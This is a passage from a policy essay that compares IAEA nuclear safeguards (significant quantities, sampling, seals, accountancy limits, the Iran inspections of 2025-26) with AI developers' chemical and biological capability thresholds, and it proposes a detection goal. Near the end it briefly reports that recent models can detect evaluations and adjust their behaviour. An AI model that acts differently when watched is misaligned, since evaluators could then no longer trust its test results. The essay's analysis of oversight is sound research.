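N is the number of items in the group, β is the acceptable chance of failing to detect the diversion, and d is the number of missing items that makes up one SQ. If inspectors check a random fraction f of the items, the probability of overlooking any particular empty can is about 1 − f, and the probability of overlooking all d empty cans is about (1 − f)^d. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for f gives the formula.

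An imaginary store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state would have to empty four cans to obtain 8 kilograms, so d is 4. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing the diversion, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 87.5, which rounds up to 88 cans. The formula is an approximation, because inspectors don't put a can back and draw it again. The exact chance of missing all four empty cans in a sample of 88 is 9.6 per cent.

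If the SQ for plutonium were 4 kilograms, two empty cans would be enough to account for a missing SQ, and the inspectors would have to check 137 cans. The next table repeats the calculation for the three detection probabilities the IAEA commonly uses.

| Intended chance of detection | Cans to check if the SQ is 8 kg | Cans to check if the SQ is 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Low (20%) | 11 | 22 |
| Medium (50%) | 32 | 59 |
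| High (90%) | 88 | 137 |

Moore estimates that halving the SQ for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, at a cost that makes any change politically difficult for an agency short of money. A lower SQ would mean more inspection work, but the doubling looks too simple. The frequency of visits to a store depends mainly on the timeliness goal, which comes from the conversion time, and lowering the SQ doesn't change that time. In this example the extra work comes from the larger sample, which doubles at the low level but grows by only 56 per cent at the high one. But at a bulk plant, a 4-kilogram goal would halve the permissible standard error to about 1.2 kilograms, and more frequent visits might not be enough to achieve that.

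The can calculation assumes that each can is either full or empty and that the inspector's measurements contain no error. A diverter might instead remove 40 grams from each of the 200 cans, which would also yield 8 kilograms. Since every can would then be short, the formula gives a sample of only three, but the inspector must detect a shortage of 2 per cent. Under the 3.3σ rule, that requires a measurement with a standard error of about 0.6 per cent, and a quick radiation reading may not be that precise.

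The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods. Inspectors use quick checks on many items to find those that are largely or wholly empty (gross defects), better instruments on fewer items to find those with a substantial part missing (partial defects), and the most precise measurements on a few to find small shortages (bias defects). Because inspectors may measure a defective item without detecting the defect, the actual chance of detection can be lower than the level the planners chose.

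A state could also borrow cans from another plant to fill the gaps while inspectors are present. If the inspectors visited the two plants in different weeks, they would count the same plutonium twice. To guard against this, the agency can inspect both plants at the same time or within a few days of each other.

### Seals and cameras between inventories

Measuring 88 cans every month would be slow and would expose inspectors to radiation. Once they have verified a store's contents, they can instead try to make sure nobody opens it unnoticed. The IAEA calls this preserving continuity of knowledge.

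A seal joins the movable parts of a container or door so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors identify each one by its number and distinctive markings. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, often of optical fibre, and records each opening and closing. Cameras and radiation detectors cover places where material has to move, such as the route from a reactor to its spent fuel pond. Some systems send their data and equipment status to the agency's headquarters, if the state agrees.

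In the imaginary store, an inspector on an interim visit could check the seals and the camera record and measure few or no cans. This is largely why the monthly goal for plutonium is practical. If material is hard to remeasure, for example because it is deep inside a storage cask, the inspectorate normally monitors it in two independent ways so that the agency doesn't have to repeat the whole verification if one fails.

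A broken seal does not prove a diversion, because a worker may have damaged it by accident or removed it in an emergency. Inspectors resolve the doubt by measuring the material. Seals and cameras can reduce the accountancy needed between inventories, but they can't replace it.

### The goals inside the state-level approach

Until about 2000, the IAEA used this arithmetic to set inspections plant by plant. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) call this the facility-level concept and distinguish it from integrated safeguards, which the agency developed around 2000, and from the state-level concept, which it introduced in 2004. Under the facility-level concept, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, a catalogue compiled between 1988 and 1995 that listed what they should do at each type of plant and how often. The IAEA assumed that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a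 weapon, so plants with the same kinds and amounts of material received much the same inspections everywhere.

The system made the agency's performance easy to score. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017), by a former IAEA deputy director general for safeguards, describes the scoring. A plant fully attained the quantity component of the inspection goal if inspectors had satisfied all the relevant criteria, and partially attained it if they had covered only the most likely diversion routes. It partially attained the timeliness component if, among other conditions, inspectors had carried out the required checks in more than 70 per cent of the intervals. In 2000, inspectors fully attained the quantity component at 88 per cent of the 276 plants with direct-use material. Failure to attain a component meant that inspectors had not done enough to rule out diversion, but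 it was not in itself evidence of diversion. The agency then looked for the cause of the failure and asked the state to correct it.

Under the state-level approach, analysts consider the country as a whole and map the technically plausible paths by which it could acquire one SQ of weapons-usable material in metal form. One path might begin with diverting declared spent fuel, continue with undeclared reprocessing at a declared plant, and end at a hidden workshop. The agency sets and ranks technical objectives for detecting steps along these paths, then chooses inspections and other measures to meet them. It considers six factors particular to the state, including its nuclear industry, the quality of its own accounting system, and its record of cooperation, so two countries with identical plants may receive different inspections.

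Some governments asked whether the concept gave the agency new powers. The Director General replied in the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014) that it operated within the existing legal framework and created no new rights or obligations for either side.

The SQ remains part of the plan. It defines the end of each acquisition path and appears in performance targets, such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given time. The role of time has changed more. The 2001 glossary defined detection time as the maximum time that might pass between a diversion and its discovery. By 2022 the IAEA had redefined it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on an acquisition path, so it now depends on what the particular state could do next. Discrepancies are treated similarly: the 2001 glossary counted an unexplained difference of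 one SQ or more as a possible anomaly, while the 2022 edition refers to a "significant inventory difference" and gives no fixed amount.

These changes gave the agency flexibility but took away one way for outsiders to check its work. Heinonen notes that the guidelines for integrated safeguards still required inspectors to meet minimum quantity and timeliness goals for each plant and state. But the IAEA's annual implementation report for 2010 no longer separated the two kinds of goal, and the report for 2015 gave no attainment figures.

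## How well the nuclear numbers have held up

The IAEA still uses the quantities that SAGSI gave it as provisional guidelines in 1977. They may have lasted almost fifty years because the experts chose well, or only because governments never agreed on anything better. Critics argue that the quantities are too large, that inspectors cannot meet the goals at the biggest plants, and that the method does not account for plants that a state keeps secret. Since June 2025, the IAEA has also had severe difficulty meeting its one-month timeliness goal in Iran.

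### Are the quantities too large?

In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued for significant quantities about one-eighth the size of the IAEA's. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium for planning, compared with the IAEA's 8. If either lower figure is more accurate, a state could take enough material for a weapon and stay below the amount that inspectors aim to detect. Moore calls this an arguable "hole" in the system. He thinks the agency should acknowledge it, keep it under review, and change the values if the risk of leaving them alone becomes too great.

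Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, find Cochran and Paine convincing, at least in some contexts, but still defend the SQ. The amount of material a weapon needs depends on who is building it, and an established nuclear power can manage with much less than a terrorist group. An accurate figure would therefore have to differ for each state and come from weapon designers who cannot publish their reasons. The SQ is a single reference point, whatever the builder's skill, and governments have already agreed to use it.

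This is a good argument for having one agreed number, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 8 kilograms and not 4. The words "cannot be excluded" in the IAEA's definition also make the number harder to defend. If a skilled state can make a device with much less than 8 kilograms, that possibility cannot be excluded for some amounts well below the SQ. The SQ may work well enough as a planning convention, but its definition also contains a factual claim, which Cochran and Paine disputed.

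Cost is probably the main reason the values have not changed. Lower values would mean more inspection work and, as Moore warns, a dispute among member states over funding. States with large plutonium industries would bear the largest burden, because their plants would have to cut measurement errors to one-eighth of their current size to meet a goal one-eighth as high. A revision would also lead people to ask whether the conclusions the agency reached with the higher values were sound.

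In a 2016 article that Moore cites, Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the current values may be too lax for some materials and stricter than the risk justifies for others. If so, the IAEA could offset the work of stricter checks on some materials by relaxing checks on others, though governments would still have to agree on which checks to relax.

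Lyman separately questioned the line at 20 per cent enrichment in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025, in the article that prompted Moore to write. Lyman was concerned about uranium enriched to just below the line, which developers of some new reactors want as fuel. At 19.9 per cent, 370 kilograms of uranium is slightly less than one SQ, and one full check a year can satisfy the timeliness goal. At 20 per cent, the same weight is almost three SQs and needs a check every month.

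The IAEA already has a measure without this jump, the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The store holds 14.7 effective kilograms at 19.9 per cent enrichment and 14.8 at 20 per cent. But the IAEA does not use this measure to decide how much missing material its inspectors should notice. A sharp line is easier to administer than a sliding scale, but it also gives operators a reason to stay just below it. AI developers would have the same incentive if crossing a capability threshold brought heavy duties all at once.

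People outside the agency tend to treat SQs as a count of bombs, which leads to errors. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues give the example of a White House blog post about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the United States had helped to remove from other countries, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". The writer had divided the total weight by the 25-kilogram SQ, which counts only the uranium-235. If the average enrichment was 36 per cent, the shipment contained 144 kilograms of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs. A count based on effective kilograms gives about two. Few readers of the blog would have known that the number depends on the convention used.

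### What accountancy can detect at a large plant

At some plants, measurements cannot detect the loss of even one SQ, so its size hardly matters. In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated the smallest loss that accountancy could reliably detect at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005) describes the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and asks whether it still held fifteen years later. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a long-standing critic of plutonium fuel.

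Miller took the IAEA's expected measurement error for reprocessing plants, 1 per cent, and assumed that the operator closed the accounts once a year. By the 3.3σ rule, the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95 per cent probability was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 SQs. This implies a yearly throughput of about 7.5 tonnes and a standard error of about 75 kilograms, or more than nine SQs. If someone took exactly 8 kilograms, one SQ, the alarm would sound about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing was missing.

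Closing the accounts more often helps, as the table shows. The table extends Miller's figures to shorter intervals, assuming that the plant works evenly through the year and that the error stays at 1 per cent of throughput.

| Accounts closed | Plutonium per period | Smallest loss detectable with 95% probability | In SQs | False alarms expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 7,480 kg | 246 kg | 31 | 0.05 |
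| Monthly | 623 kg | 21 kg | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Weekly | 144 kg | 4.7 kg | 0.6 | 2.6 |

Only the weekly accounts would reveal the sudden loss of one SQ, and Miller reached the same conclusion. But a full stocktaking takes about a week in a large plant, because the operator has to clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve the discrepancies. A plant that did this every week would have no time to process fuel. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown, but its estimates add an error that the table leaves out. Frequent accounts also produce more false alarms, and they do little to detect a slow diversion if the 1 per cent error comes from a systematic bias.

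According to Lyman, the IAEA had already acknowledged that it could not meet the goal of one significant quantity in practice. Inspectors worked to a more modest goal at each plant, which the agency called the accountancy verification goal. Neither the agency's revised criteria of 1991 nor the 2001 glossary mentioned this second goal.

Some people saw the disappearance of the lower goal as a move to stricter standards. Lyman thinks it could equally have been a way of hiding "embarrassingly poor capabilities". The missing term is weak evidence for either reading. But measurements had not improved enough to make the lower goal unnecessary, since the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was still 1 per cent in 2001. While the agency had both goals, outsiders could compare what it wanted to detect with what it thought it could detect. Dropping the lower goal removed that comparison but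 did not fix the measurement problem.

Plants in Japan and Britain have had discrepancies of the size that Miller's calculation would suggest. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator could measure the residue in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kilograms. Even if all the plutonium was still in the equipment, inspectors could not rule out the loss of an SQ. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up took more than two years and cost $100 million.

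In January 2003 Japan disclosed a larger gap at a nearby reprocessing plant. Since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained. A few months later the government attributed all but 59 kilograms of the gap to radioactive decay, liquid waste and the metal tubes that had held the fuel. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

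The most telling case was an accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, where a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 24 SQs. Euratom, which applied safeguards there, had the same one-month goal as the IAEA, and Thorp's operator had said in 2001 that its near-real-time accountancy was fully operational. Yet the loss went unnoticed for eight months. The plant's safeguards staff found it first, through a discrepancy in the accounts in March 2005, so accountancy outperformed the safety instruments. But a state diverting plutonium would try to conceal the loss, which nobody at Thorp was doing.

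Miller's figure of 240 kilograms of plutonium reflects only the limits of bookkeeping. To remove that much from Rokkasho, a state would also have to get it past cameras, seals, radiation detectors and inspectors. Engineers from several countries spent more than a decade on the plant's safeguards system. But the detection probability of a camera is much harder to estimate than that of a set of scales, and Lyman had seen no report on the plant that claimed the system would meet the IAEA's goals. The system's designers wrote that the most important factor in their success was full cooperation from the state and the operator, which inspectors could not expect from a government that was diverting plutonium.

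Lyman still wants stricter goals. He argues that a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent is too low after the attacks of September 2001, and that people who put up with false alarms at airport security should accept more of them from plutonium plants. The comparison is weak because a false alarm about plutonium puts a government under suspicion of building a bomb, rather than delaying a traveller for a few minutes.

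The problem also affects only a few plants. In 2005 Rokkasho was the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. When material is in countable items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans, inspectors can detect the loss of one SQ with their existing sampling methods. The SQ has therefore worked well as a goal for items but badly for large flows of powder and liquid.

### Plants that nobody declared

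Neither better measurements nor a smaller SQ would have revealed Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium, because it relied largely on uranium that Iraq had never declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found it in place. By the IAEA's own criteria these inspections went well. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that the secret programme was large and that part of it was at Tuwaitha, the research centre where the agency had been checking the declared fuel.

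This danger arose when practitioners took paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 as the whole objective of safeguards. The agency's Board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state with a protocol in force tells the agency about more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. Under the state-level approach, analysts then check the state's declarations for inconsistencies with satellite images, trade records and everything else they know about the country.

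These measures are largely qualitative because the accountancy calculations cannot be done for a secret plant. Calculating the material unaccounted for requires a declared opening stock, which a secret plant does not have. The sampling formula requires the number of items in the store, but inspectors have no list of undeclared buildings to sample from. A swab can reveal that somebody handled enriched uranium in a room, but usually not how much, and the state may have an innocent explanation. Analysts can judge that a country's declarations are consistent with the evidence, but they cannot justify attaching a 95 per cent probability to that judgement.

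Lyman notes that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol would not ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity. Lyman also warns the agency against pursuing the search for undeclared activities at the expense of accountancy. A state that can build a secret enrichment plant may not need to steal from a declared one, but a terrorist group with an insider's help might want only enough plutonium for a weapon or two. Still, the experience of Iraq suggests that a detection goal for AI would need to be paired with a separate way of finding undeclared models.

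Iran shows how the qualitative side works when a state has no protocol in force. Iran applied its protocol provisionally until February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that Iran has sent no updated declarations since then, and that inspectors have had no access under the protocol to sites and other locations. The agency had meanwhile found traces of uranium at places that Iran had not declared, and spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on this undeclared material. The Board did not have to show that an SQ was missing. It also found, as paragraph 19 provides, that inspectors could not rule out diversion.

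### Iran after June 2025

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. At that point it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

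The stock, enriched to 60 per cent, contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half SQs, which is the source of the figure of ten bombs in press reports. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) repeats the figure from an interview with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, who added that it did not mean Iran had such a weapon. The uranium would need further enrichment first. In effective kilograms, the stock is about 159, which is closer to six SQs than ten.

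Iran's material counts as highly enriched, so the one-month timeliness goal applied. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency reminded Iran of this at the end of July 2025 and told it that verification was already overdue. Iran had by then enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November.

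Inspectors returned to the plants that the attacks had spared, but not to the ones that held the enriched uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium. Without access, the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing. After more than eight months without a check of Iran's uranium, it called one "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped throughout Iran. By early June inspectors had returned to only one site, the Bushehr power station.

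| Date | Time since the last checks on the 60% uranium | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | About six weeks | The IAEA tells Iran that verification is overdue |
| 27 February 2026 | Over eight months | The IAEA calls it "long overdue" |
| 10 June 2026 | Nearly a year | The Board tells Iran to declare its remaining stock and admit inspectors |
| 9 September 2026 | Nearly fifteen months | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council |
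| 13 November 2026 | Seventeen months | The IAEA still cannot locate the uranium |

The Board voted 23 to 3 in September, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It was the first such report on Iran in twenty years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The formal basis for the report was the finding of June 2025, not the missed deadline. In a joint statement (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States called the report mandatory and said that the Board had put it off for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

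Few people expected the report to achieve much. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in the Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The same procedure had more effect in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran at that time to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not.

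Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported Iran's legal argument that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. It also noted that military action had followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. A government in that position may well conclude that telling inspectors where its uranium is would also reveal the location to the air forces that bombed the country. The four Western powers reply that no technical or safety problem now prevents access, and Grossi has told Iran that it cannot make safeguards conditional on an end to perceived threats.

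The SQ and the timeliness goal partly worked in this case. Within about six weeks, the IAEA could tell Iran that a check was late, without having to show that anyone had moved the uranium or planned to use it. Iran, Russia and China have contested the legal basis of the Board's actions, but they do not seem to have disputed the agreed one-month interval.

The IAEA's records still show 440.9 kilograms of uranium in Iran, but without a new measurement inspectors cannot calculate how much is missing. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. The rest could be under rubble, in another tunnel or in a secret workshop, and a missed inspection deadline does not show which. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the four Western powers were again asking Iran to let inspectors in.

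## The case for AI capability thresholds as detection goals

The IAEA could say within weeks that its check of Iran's uranium was overdue, even though it did not know where the uranium was. The BWC and the CWC set no such deadline for checking whether an AI model might help someone make a weapon. They ban the weapons but assign no one to detect when that help becomes available. One practical argument for filling this gap with capability thresholds is that AI companies have already written them, test their models against them and publish results.

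AI companies wrote their capability thresholds to guide their own precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* presents them as "if-then" commitments, under which a developer should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. An outside body could adopt the same level as a detection goal and ask whether it would notice a model that had reached it, without changing the developer's duty to take precautions.

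### The thresholds in force in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise require.

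Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives figures for these thresholds only in footnotes to CB-2. In the scenario the footnotes describe, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. The figures don't specify how much more likely success must become. The policy is more exact about the automation of AI research, where one test is whether models could replace the company's whole research staff at a cost within a factor of five.

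In September 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 against both thresholds. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company "conservatively" treats the model as having CB-1 abilities. It placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty, because the model's new ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June card for the previous model, had already called the CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

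OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which it was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole production process through connected equipment without human help.

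The only number in OpenAI's definition of High is the year 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that OpenAI does not say whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference.

OpenAI's latest capability rating is for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, after it passed OpenAI's indicative cut-offs on three of four tests.

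Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm can in principle be calculated by multiplying an event's probability by its size, but the framework gives no value for it. The company also sets an early-warning mark below the level, and in August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that mark. Nuclear inspectors use a similar margin, setting their alarm at half the loss they aim to detect.

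The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk that a model lowers the barriers to chemical or biological attack or makes an attack worse, whoever the attacker is, but each company defines its own measurable tiers of risk. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 in the framework it wrote to comply with the code and with a California law, so these two thresholds already have a small role in public regulation.

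| Threshold | Actor assumed | Number in the definition | A model judged against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | None | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026): treated as reaching it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Only in footnotes that describe the scenario | Claude Mythos 5.1: judged below it, with some uncertainty |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with relevant basic training | The baseline year, 2021 | GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026): rated High |
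| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working unaided | None | GPT-Rosalind-6: rated below it |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Actors with low to medium resources | None | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025): reached the early-warning mark |
| EU code of practice | Any malicious actor | None in common | No common verdict, since each company sets its own tiers |

Anthropic and OpenAI have set roughly similar thresholds without a treaty. Both have a lower level for helping people with little training and a higher one for helping experts develop new weapons. But their baselines differ, since OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic's CB-2 compares it with those of 2023. A common threshold would need one fixed baseline year. If the baseline moved forward with the technology, each new model might add little to what its predecessor offered, and a long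 series of small improvements would never cross the threshold.

### The nuclear and AI elements side by side

The elements of a nuclear detection goal all have possible counterparts in AI, though developers have filled in only some of them.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | What developers have now |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium | Capability level | Definitions in words, such as CB-1 and High |
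| Material category: metal, compounds, irradiated fuel | Type of model access: filtered, vetted, without safeguards, possession of the weights | Different access rules for the same model |
| Conversion time | Time from access to harm | No figure in the thresholds |
| Timeliness goal | Evaluation interval | Tests before release, and periodic reports |
| Detection probability | Chance that tests reveal the ability | No stated probability |
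| False alarm probability | Chance that tests wrongly attribute the ability to a model | No stated probability |

The most convincing parallel is between material category and model access. The SQ for plutonium is the same in metal as in spent fuel, but the conversion time is longer for spent fuel. Likewise, two AI products can contain the same model but leave a would-be weapon-maker with different amounts of work. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. Infobae reports that in a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent. With refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 per cent.

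Anthropic makes the same division. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The company also uses a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, for some tests. A stolen copy of the weights would belong in the most sensitive category because the thief could modify the model. The comparison with spent fuel is limited, because every state that wants plutonium from spent fuel needs its own plant or access to someone else's, whereas one person who finds a way round a model's filters can publish the method for others to use.

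The time elements fit less well, because SAGSI derived its detection times from conversion times and developers have not set their testing intervals this way. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The interval therefore reflected how long good testing takes rather than how long a user would need to do harm.

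Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. It also sets itself a 30-day deadline for analysing some models that only its staff use, but that covers the risks of misaligned AI and automated research, not chemical or biological weapons. A detection goal could set a deadline that runs from an earlier point, when a model is finished, because someone could steal the weights before the model is released.

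Developers publish plenty of evidence relevant to detection probability but no figure for it. An expert panel rated Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the CB-2 verdict is based mostly on such exercises.

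*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) also notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Nuclear inspectors face deceptive operators, but the plutonium itself does not react to being weighed. A detection probability for AI tests would have to account for this behaviour as well as for the chance that an evaluator asks the wrong questions.

### Why a rough threshold might be good enough

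The history of the SQ suggests that an AI threshold can be usable before it is exact. SAGSI's values were provisional and rested partly on policy, yet the IAEA has used them to plan inspections for almost fifty years. By that standard, Anthropic's thresholds can be used even though the company admits it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one.

SAGSI's experts could disagree about how many kilograms of nuclear material mattered, but they shared a unit of measurement. AI evaluators have no comparable unit. An international group would have to choose one, such as the success rate of a defined group of people at a defined task, before it could debate the threshold's value.

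The SQ also shows that a numerical threshold need not weaken the biological and chemical bans by making everything below it acceptable, since diverting less than an SQ to weapons is still a breach. A government that made a biological weapon with the help of a model far below CB-1 would still violate the BWC. A vaccine laboratory would not commit a violation just by using a model above CB-2. The general purpose criterion would still determine what is lawful. Evaluators would use the threshold to decide which models to examine most closely, without having to guess the intentions of millions of users.

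The IAEA defines an SQ as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device "cannot be excluded", and AI developers have come to use almost the same test. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) contains the evaluations. OpenAI also treated a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks as High capability, although its *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

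OpenAI used this exact phrase about cyberattacks in early August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI then ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, that the model had reached the Critical level. This case shows why a developer might act when it can't rule out a dangerous capability, though one case in another field doesn't show that the same would happen in biology.

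The parallel is not exact, because the IAEA applied "cannot be excluded" only once, to set an amount for every state. Inspectors do not have to apply it again when they measure plutonium, whereas AI developers apply it to each model. In that respect, the developers' practice is closer to paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, which lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. In both cases the party under suspicion has to provide the reassurance, but an AI developer usually decides for itself whether that reassurance is good enough.

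Treating a model as over a threshold when that is uncertain also has a drawback, which matters more for detection than for precaution. Anthropic explains that once it has the right safeguards in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible for a company deciding which filters to use. An outside body would want the measurements to continue, because "treated as CB-1" can describe a model that barely helps a novice or one that helps a great deal. If every leading model has the same label, evaluators can't use it to decide which ones to examine first.

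Capability thresholds have the advantage of measuring what people worry about. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that they would be the more direct basis for regulation, although he builds his own proposal on computing power. He objects that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. A detection goal can accommodate this delay if someone tests the finished model before others gain access to it, but it can't prevent the training.

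### A sample goal

A detection goal for AI might read:

> If a model raises group G's success rate at reference task R by at least U above baseline B, an outside evaluator should be able to detect this with probability of at least P within T days of the model first becoming available through access type A. The evaluator should wrongly flag no more than a share F of the models that fall below this threshold.

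A, G and R need careful definitions in words, and B needs a date, which developers have already shown how to supply. U, T, P and F need numbers. Developers currently have something like T but nothing in common for U, P or F.

U, the smallest increase in the completion rate that the goal covers, is the closest counterpart to the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of novices complete the reference task with the baseline tools and 16 per cent complete it with the model. The goal would cover this model if U were five percentage points, but not if it were ten. Like SAGSI's detection probability, the choice of U depends partly on evidence, here about how many people might try, and partly on a policy decision about how much extra risk governments will accept.

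One value of U could not serve for both novices and well-resourced teams, because CB-2 asks whether a model can replace a specialist. A better measure there might be the share of the gap between generalists and specialists that the model closes:

U = (generalists with the model − generalists without it) ÷ (specialists without it − generalists without it)

If generalists scored 20 points alone and 50 with the model, and specialists scored 60 alone, the model would close 30 points of the 40-point gap, so U would be 0.75. A body could then debate whether "functionally substitute", Anthropic's phrase for CB-2, means a U of 0.75, 0.9 or 1.

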